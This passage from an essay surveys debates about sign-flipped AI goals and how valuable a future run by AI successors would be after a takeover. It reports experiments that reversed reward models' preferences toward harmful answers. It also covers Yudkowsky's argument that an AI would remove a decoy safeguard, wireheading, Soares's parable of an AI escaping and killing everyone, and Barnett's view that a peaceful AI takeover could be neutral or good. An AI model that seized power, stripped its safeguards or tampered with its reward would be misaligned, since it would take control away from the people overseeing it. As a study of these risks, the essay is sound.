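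Puri and Prakash (2026) have since reversed a reward model's preferences on purpose. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, they retrained two open reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer in each pair labelled as the better one. Before retraining, one of the models preferred the harmful answer in none of 799 test pairs from eight fields, including law and home safety. It preferred the harmful answer in 88% of them after medical training and 98% after financial training. Its score on a general test of reward models fell by only about 5 points, from 84%. When they trained the same model to prefer polite medical answers instead, it chose harmful advice in only 10% of the pairs.

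The reversal was much weaker outside practical advice. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the retrained models chose the harmful answer 17% and 37% of the time. Language models trained on the same pairs also changed less than the reward models did. These experiments show that a system can keep most of its abilities while many of its preferences reverse, but they did not come close to producing an AI that wants the opposite of everything people value.

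### Keeping away from the worst designs

Yudkowsky (2017) calls an AI a hyperexistential risk if its outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry for the reference site Arbital, he recommends keeping an AI's design far from any design that poses this risk. An AI that maximizes V breaks this rule because changing one sign would turn it into an AI that maximizes −V. Its description of V would also show which threats against it would be most effective.

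One possible fix is to add a decoy, W, to the AI's goals, so that it maximizes V + W. Under W, the worst possible event is a certain meaningless string of characters appearing on a piece of paper. If the sign of this goal flips, the AI covers the universe with such papers, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. But Yudkowsky expects the AI to remove this protection. It would realize that nobody would make the papers unless its own goals mentioned them, so the safest way to prevent them would be to leave W out of any successor it built.

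The decoy could instead be something harmless that would happen at least once anyway, with a weight low enough that the AI would make only a small effort to prevent it. Yudkowsky prefers to leave a full description of human values out of early AIs, especially the parts about what people consider worse than death. Such an AI would do limited tasks and avoid any side effects its operators had not approved. Its trainers could give the same "bad" label to death and to anything worse, so reversing its goals would not single out the worse outcomes.

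This precaution deliberately leaves values out, which has drawbacks. An AI that treats death and torture as equally bad has no reason to choose death over torture when it must allow one of them. It would also lack many of the values needed to decide what to do with whole galaxies, so people could not trust it with that decision. Yudkowsky intends the advice for early AIs with limited tasks.

He thinks the precaution is practical because far fewer AI designs lead to fates worse than death than to ordinary catastrophes. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is probably close in design to one that would destroy it, just as a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is close to one that gets −34. Developers can only try to prevent the errors that lead to ordinary catastrophes. But most simple goals would lead an AI to kill people without torturing them, so developers may be able to stay far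 from designs that lead to fates worse than death.

### The same futures on three moral views

The table compares five AIs, using invented amounts of happiness and suffering. The best feasible future has 1 unit of happiness and no suffering. A classical utilitarian subtracts suffering from happiness. The suffering-focused view used here does the same but gives suffering 100 times as much weight. On the autonomy view, a life adds value if the mind living it directs it, and subtracts the same amount if that mind rejects it but can't leave.

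| What the AI makes | Happiness | Suffering | Classical utilitarian | Suffering-focused | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips, with a few workers that feel pain | 0 | 0.000001 | −0.000001 | −0.0001 | About 0 |
| Happy minds without variety | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Slightly above 0 |
| Minds without consent; 10% want to leave | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.49 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Minds without concern for suffering; 60% want to leave | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −29.8 | −0.2 |
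| The reverse of what people value | 0 | 1 | −1 | −100 | −1 |

In the third row, the AI arranges everything for the minds that don't want to leave, so their lives have no value on the autonomy view. In the fourth, these minds direct their own lives. A classical utilitarian much prefers the minds without consent to the paperclips, while the other two views prefer the paperclips.

If the AI in the fourth row let minds leave, and those that left had borne all the suffering, its future would be worth 0.2 on the first two views and 0.4 on the third. Respect for consent can therefore partly make up for a lack of concern about suffering. But it would not protect animals that can't refuse, or workers the AI had designed never to object. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the possibility that owning a being with moral status is wrong even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work, in which case a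 future full of contented workers could still be bad.

Some suffering-focused views give happiness no weight. On these views, no future is better than one without suffering. An empty universe is therefore as good as the best feasible future, so the lottery scale cannot be used.

### Would distorted kindness still be kind?

If only a small range of goals would lead to futures worse than death, a wide miss may be much more likely than a near one. But developers don't choose goals at random, and the closer they get to human values, the more of their failures will be near misses. The rarity of terrible goals among all possible goals is therefore weak evidence of how often developers' failures would be terrible.

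Most near misses may still be good. An AI that wanted happy minds would probably check whether they were happy and redesign any that weren't. So for the AI to create miserable creatures, as in Tomasik's example, its test for happiness must also be wrong, perhaps because it counts smiles.

Sotala and Gloor discuss Carl Shulman's argument for optimism. If civilizations use some resources to produce as much pleasure as possible and others to produce as much suffering as possible, and both are equally efficient, even a weak preference for pleasure gives a positive total. On a suffering-focused view, though, a future that devotes 51 galaxies to pleasure and 49 to suffering is a catastrophe. Sotala and Gloor add that bad events tend to affect people more strongly than good ones. They also argue that competition may push a civilization in effectively random directions, and that random changes are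 likely to harm what people value.

Tomasik also doubts that near misses are worse than wide misses overall. An AI with slightly wrong values might know enough to avoid the worst agony, while a paperclip maximizer would have no objection to simulating it. The near-miss AI might also misunderstand consciousness and create far fewer minds that feel anything. But he thinks that AIs whose values have something like a reversed sign could be so terrible that even a small chance of one matters.

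Giving an AI present human values would not remove the risk either. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that this could make people's current moral blind spots permanent. An AI that exactly copied present attitudes to farmed animals might spread factory farms through space.

### Does this count against alignment work?

There would be almost no near misses if nobody tried to give AIs human values, and none if everyone succeeded perfectly. Tomasik therefore expects alignment research to increase the risk of near misses at first and then reduce it. He compares this to the Laffer curve, on which a government collects no revenue at a tax rate of either 0% or 100%.

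Whether the risk is worth taking depends partly on how bad the worst outcome is. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1, extinction is worth 0, and a future with the sign reversed is worth −*v*. If an attempt to give an AI human values leads to the best future with probability *s* and the reversed one with probability *p*, and any other failure is as good as extinction, its expected value is *s* − *pv*. Taking *p* as 1 in 30,000, the higher of the forum estimates, the attempt beats certain extinction on a view where *v* is 1 as long as *s* is above 1 in 30,000. If *v* is 10,000, the most extreme figure in Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrative table, *s* has to be above one third.

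Someone who cares only about suffering has less to gain. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could. Removing that millionth would be a small gain, while an AI whose goal had its sign reversed, so that it maximized suffering, would create nearly all the rest. If the chance of a reversed sign is greater than one in a million, adding concern for suffering to an AI's goals makes things worse on average. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic and has no settled opinion about whether concern for suffering does more harm than good. He suspects, though, that such concern is quite positive among people able to research the problem.

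He thinks people worried about near misses can do more good by studying how to avoid them than by changing how much alignment research gets done. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-Focused AI Safety*, similarly recommends "fail-safe" measures that steer AI away from the worst futures, because this may be much easier than getting everything right. *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* presents such measures as an addition to alignment work. Classical utilitarians also have reason to support these measures, provided the measures don't make good futures much less likely.

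## What an AI trained on human data might make of the future

A language model learns from vast amounts of human writing before anyone trains it to pursue a goal. An AI built from one would therefore know what people mean by friendship, pain and boredom, though it might not care about any of them. Several writers have estimated how good the future would be if such an AI took control of it. Their estimates range from almost worthless to about as good as a future run by people, partly because they expect different things from training and partly because they measure the future against different standards.

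### Seventy per cent of what?

The writer John David Pressman imagines AIs that kill everyone and then spread through the universe. If they began as models trained on human culture, kept learning, and found roughly the same things rewarding as people do, he estimates that their civilization would achieve about 70% of the possible value. The number is his personal judgment, and he says he chose it with a bias towards humans.

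The 70% reflects a discount for quality rather than a smaller share of resources, since the successors would use all the galaxies that people might have used. But Pressman sometimes measures it against the universe's potential value and sometimes against what people would have made of the universe. If people would achieve only 5% to 10% of the best feasible value, as MacAskill expects, 70% of that is 3.5% to 7%. The successors could then do nearly as well as people and still score close to zero on the lottery scale.

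Pressman uses the figure to choose between two buttons. One pauses AI development for 30 years, with a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills about 95% of people and permanently leaves the survivors without industry. The other builds AI, with a 10% chance that humanlike successors kill and replace everyone. He treats the ruined Earth as almost worthless because it might support about 6 × 10¹⁴ years of human life, compared with at least 10³⁴ in space. If a human future in space is worth 1 and the ruined Earth 0, the pause is worth 0.85 and building AI is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97.

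The 70% hardly matters to this choice. Pressman says he would prefer the pause if the AI were a paperclip maximizer, but building AI still scores 0.90 when the successors are worth nothing. The pause scores higher only if their future is worth less than −0.5. His conclusion depends mostly on the guess that war during a pause is more likely than an AI takeover without one. If both risks were 10%, the value of the successors would decide the choice, and the buttons would be equal if the successors were worth nothing.

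In 2018, Paul Christiano set a stricter standard, calling an AI a good successor if he would rather give it the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI (one that tries to do what people want) and a 10% chance of extinction. If the aligned AI's future counts as 1 and extinction as 0, a good successor's future must be worth more than 0.9. Pressman's humanlike species, at 0.7, would not meet that standard.

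Christiano guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms might recover 25% of the expected value lost by failing to build an aligned one. He added that more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%. His clearest candidate for a good successor was a civilization that people had evolved inside a computer simulation, rather than a language model. Its members would have come from much the same process as humans, and he doubted that details such as the size of their planet would matter morally. He imagined civilizations testing their simulated counterparts for niceness and trading places with them, instead of each accepting a 10% risk of extinction. He admitted that this was an insane and hopelessly impractical way to build an AI. Applying his 25% estimate to an AI trained on human text therefore requires a separate argument that such an AI would resemble an evolved civilization.

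### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

Pressman tests his hope for humanlike successors against Yudkowsky's statement in an interview that a good future contains "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun". Pressman thinks it 80% likely that the successors would be conscious. His doubt comes from tree search, the method chess programs use to look ahead through many sequences of moves. He assumes that searching is not conscious, so an AI that did most of its thinking by search rather than in its neural networks would be less likely to feel anything. Language models already seem self-aware to him, partly because they can answer questions about their earlier intentions, but he leaves open whether they have feelings.

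In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, argues more broadly that sophisticated AIs may well be conscious. Humans and octopuses both seem to be conscious, but their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in animals with such different brains, it is probably not rare. One reader replied that this won't persuade people who think of intelligence as skill at achieving goals. They can accept that consciousness evolved several times and still ask why it should come with that skill rather than with some other part of an animal's mind.

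Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they doubt that a superintelligence would necessarily be conscious in the ways that matter. Even if it were, they think it would be unlikely to want a universe full of flourishing conscious minds, and they expect the galaxies it rebuilt to be "empty and lifeless places".

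Yudkowsky and Soares call their values cosmopolitan, meaning that they care about the welfare of any mind, whatever it is made of and however strange its desires. They object that most possible minds are not cosmopolitan themselves. A superintelligence that didn't care about other minds would probably take all the resources it could reach, leaving no room for other civilizations, so anyone who wants a future full of different ways of life has a reason not to give it absolute power. Yudkowsky and Soares would not mind if a diverse civilization one day chose to create a few such minds, with safeguards.

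They illustrate the point with a 2023 parable by Soares. An engineer doubts that an AI would be obsessed with one thing. A colleague replies that people would look obsessed to a machine that wanted titanium cubes, because people would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy civilizations and never spare one for cubes. The engineer then hopes that the AI's values will at least be complex. At that moment the AI becomes superintelligent and escapes. It kills everyone on Earth, along with young alien civilizations elsewhere, and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. The puppets look vaguely human, and their exaggerated dances satisfy drives the AI picked up in training. No two puppets say the same thing. The shows have no audience, because the AI never had feelings and has long since taken itself apart to make more of them.

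The parable is a good reply to anyone who thinks complex values are enough. The puppet shows are complex, varied and similar to human life, yet most people would see nothing in them worth having. Variety also depends on what someone counts as a difference, which is the point of the remark about titanium cubes. People might see no difference between an AI's carefully varied puppets, just as the cube machine would see none between human lives that seem very different to people.

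But this verdict depends on the puppets' lack of experience. If they could feel and loved dancing, a classical utilitarian might rate their future highly, but if they hated it, the future would be far worse than an empty one. Soares stipulates that nobody feels anything, so the story can't show how likely that outcome is with an AI trained on human data. Barnett could accept everything in the parable and still expect a real AI civilization to be full of conscious minds.

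### Boredom, caring and fun

Pressman splits the rest of Yudkowsky's phrase into smaller questions and gives each a probability. Wireheading here means triggering one's own reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

| Would the successors... | Pressman's probability |
|---|---|
| be conscious? | 80% |
| consist of more than one mind? | 90% |
| care about each other, if they want to have fun? | 99% |
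| get bored? | 90% |
| avoid wireheading? | 80% |
| keep learning actively? | 90% |
| feel that they have a will of their own? | 50% (not counted) |

The first six probabilities multiply to about 46%. Pressman lowers this to a third because his list leaves things out. If the valuable successors are worth 70% of a human future and the other two thirds of cases are worth nothing, the average outcome is worth about 23% of a human future.

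Pressman treats boredom as part of having fun. He regards it as a general mechanism that any working agent is likely to need, rather than one value among many, like a taste for fatty food. A model that predicts what comes next from what came before can get stuck in a loop, because each repetition makes another more likely, so it needs some way to break out. He thinks human boredom may be the same mechanism acting over longer periods, or a push to explore when learning slows down. He stops at 90% because people wouldn't value some versions of boredom.

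Like the argument from exploration, Pressman's argument is a better reason to expect variety in an AI's own work than in the lives of other minds it creates. It is stronger if the successors live in the future they make, because each of them could then get bored with repetition in its own life.

Pressman points out that a clever enough planner will notice that tampering with its reward, known as wireheading, is easier than earning it. People could make plans to get heroin, but most don't, because they have learned to fear that kind of pleasure. He hopes AIs will learn a similar caution from long tasks with checkable results, where an agent that fools itself about one step is likely to fail at the whole task. He also expects that developers will have to solve wireheading before they can build useful general agents. He admits that the worst case would be a form of cheating that developers don't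 need to solve until an AI is already superintelligent.

His 99% estimate that the AIs would care about others depends on their wanting fun. He reasons that beings that enjoy games will want others to play with and will have to treat them well enough to keep them playing. He concedes that this isn't quite kindness, since it is concern for others as a means. It could disappear if unconscious playmates turned out to be just as entertaining.

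He gives active learning 90% because the successful agents he knows of, including some that play *Minecraft*, set themselves a series of new things to learn. He leaves out the sense of having a will of one's own because he thinks it matters more that nobody feels trapped. Someone who considers self-direction essential would include it, which would halve the total to 23%.

Pressman also estimates the chance of a future with nothing of value. He multiplies the chances that each of the six things is missing and gets 4 in 10 million. He finds this a little extreme and says his numbers should not be taken literally, but the main problem is that his method counts only futures in which all six are missing. If a lack of consciousness is enough to make a future worthless, the chance of that is at least 20% by his own figures.

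Like the toy model with five random factors, the multiplication assumes that the failures are independent. But an AI that relied heavily on search might be both less conscious and more likely to exploit flaws in its goals. If failures tended to occur together in this way, the chance of everything going right could be as high as 79%.

### Human concepts without human goals

Pressman finds it encouraging that different AI models tend to represent the world in similar ways, even when trained on different tasks. He therefore doubts that the first very capable AIs will be paperclip maximizers. Iceman, who wrote *Friendship is Optimal*, has gone further and retracted the story as a prediction, because language models learn human values from text and don't seem to have the kind of utility function his fictional AI had. Pressman thinks the retraction was premature, and accepts that models that represent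 the world similarly can still have very different goals.

Barnett also grants that an AI could learn human concepts without human preferences, but he expects its preferences to be similar too, because human ideas about what is valuable appear throughout the training data. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he calls it largely arbitrary to favour "human values" over "AI values", because AIs will probably be conscious and share most human moral concepts.

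Christiano had already questioned the idea that people should be happy with whatever their AI descendants choose to do. He thought it came from comparing AIs to children, and that comparing them to companies would be just as accurate. An automated PepsiCo, for example, might spread through the universe, maximizing something like profit. A company is full of people who understand love and friendship, but it can still pursue something else.

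Barnett replies that an AI might feel satisfaction when PepsiCo's profits rise. He thinks a person's desire for a luxury watch has no more moral worth than an AI's desire for a paperclip, but that satisfying either could make a conscious being happy. Under preference utilitarianism, which values the satisfaction of preferences, satisfying the AI's desire might count even if the AI isn't conscious.

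Christiano's essay separates two questions that this reply treats as one. Mistreating an AI can be wrong even if giving it everything it wants would not be good. In the discussion that followed, he also doubted that valuable experiences would be common if they arose only as a side effect, because nobody would be optimizing for them. A critic of Barnett made the same point, arguing that even two civilizations that both tried to create good experiences might disagree about which were best. By the critic's rough estimate, one could easily produce only a hundredth as much value per unit of computing power by the other's standards. Barnett answered that a mind's happiness counts equally whether the mind creates it for itself or someone else does so out of kindness. That is true of any one mind, but the critic was concerned with how many happy minds there would be and how happy they could become.

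Training may also become less focused on human values. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, notes that developers are running out of internet text and may train future AIs mostly on automated tasks with automatic rewards, such as programming. An AI might then come to want steady progress, tidy code and no effort beyond what the task requires. Davidson thinks such an AI could waste much of the future on things people would find worthless. He still expects it to create a great deal of value, because developers would also train it to be helpful, honest and harmless. This amounts to an AI that gives human values limited weight, and the result would depend on how it divided its resources. As one remedy, he suggests training a programming AI in a simulated company and occasionally grading how it treats its colleagues and customers.

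### Better than which humans?

Barnett's case depends as much on a low opinion of humans as on a high opinion of AIs. He observes that few people are total utilitarians and that people create conscious beings mostly to use them, for example for meat. He expects people with aligned AIs to spend most of their wealth on themselves. He concludes that aligning AI with human preferences may be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian, but he considers it clearly valuable for anyone who wants the human species to survive or cares mainly about people alive today.

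Another critic answered with a toy model. Suppose there are a million value systems that use human moral concepts, and yours is one of them. Humanity and an AI civilization each hold 1,000 of these systems, chosen at random and weighted equally, except that humanity's selection certainly includes yours. Your system then gets a thousandth of humanity's resources. The AIs have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of holding it, so its expected share of their resources is a millionth. Human control is therefore a thousand times better for you, even though hardly any humans agree with you. The model counts every other value system as worthless to you, which is a strong form of value fragility. If sharing human moral concepts were enough to make a future fairly good, most of the gap would disappear.

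In *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett says it would count against his view if AIs turned out not to be conscious, or to be less utilitarian than people. He thinks few of his opponents have argued for either claim. *A reflection on the posts I have written* calls human extinction an unimaginable tragedy for the people who die, but not the loss of all future value, because an AI civilization would continue. In later comments, Barnett says a violent takeover would be bad, but a peaceful transfer of power through law and trade would probably be good or at least neutral.

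Davidson compares AIs with a narrower group, people who would use AI to seize control of the world. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Current AIs seem nicer to him than most people, because developers reward them for behaving well, while evolution often favored selfishness.

An AI that seized power would not be a typical AI, though, and Davidson explains how this could reverse the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goodness of AIs' values is normally distributed with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 30, while humans have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If only those below 40 would seize power, about 16% of each group would do so. The AIs among them would average 24 and the humans 35. Davidson is much more uncertain about AI values than about human ones, so learning that an AI had taken over should lower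 his opinion of its values more than learning the same about a human.

He replies that seizing power may depend less on having bad long-term goals than on being willing to break rules, so a takeover would be stronger evidence that developers had failed to make the AI obedient than that they had failed to make it kind. If goals made no difference to whether an AI seized power, the averages in the example would stay at 70 and 50. He also thinks a human who seized power would probably be unusually self-obsessed, and more likely than an AI to be vengeful or sadistic. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the note recalled earlier discussions that weighed the same considerations and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better.

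Even if Davidson is right, his comparison doesn't show that an AI's future would be good. An AI that achieved 2% of the best feasible value would do better than a dictator who achieved 1%.

### Which missing value would change their minds?

For Pressman, consciousness matters most. He would accept successors with no sense of free will, and his 70% figure already allows for some differences in taste. But a universe of unconscious search programs would not be the humanlike civilization he has in mind. Whether the successors get bored is less likely to change his verdict, because he expects any competent agent to have some form of boredom.

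Barnett's answer depends on which kind of utilitarianism he applies. If only happiness counts, a future of unconscious AIs would have no value, and he would have to agree with Yudkowsky and Soares. If satisfied preferences count even without consciousness, almost no missing human value would matter to him as long as the AIs got what they wanted. The puppet shows might then have some value, if the machinery running them still has preferences.

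To be reassured, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Soares would want the AI to aim at something worth having as well as be conscious, and for Yudkowsky and Soares that includes room for other minds to flourish. A conscious PepsiCo that enjoyed its profits would fail that test. Davidson's note doesn't discuss consciousness. He would worry most about AIs losing the kindness and honesty that developers now train into them, and he thinks developers can still influence how much remains.
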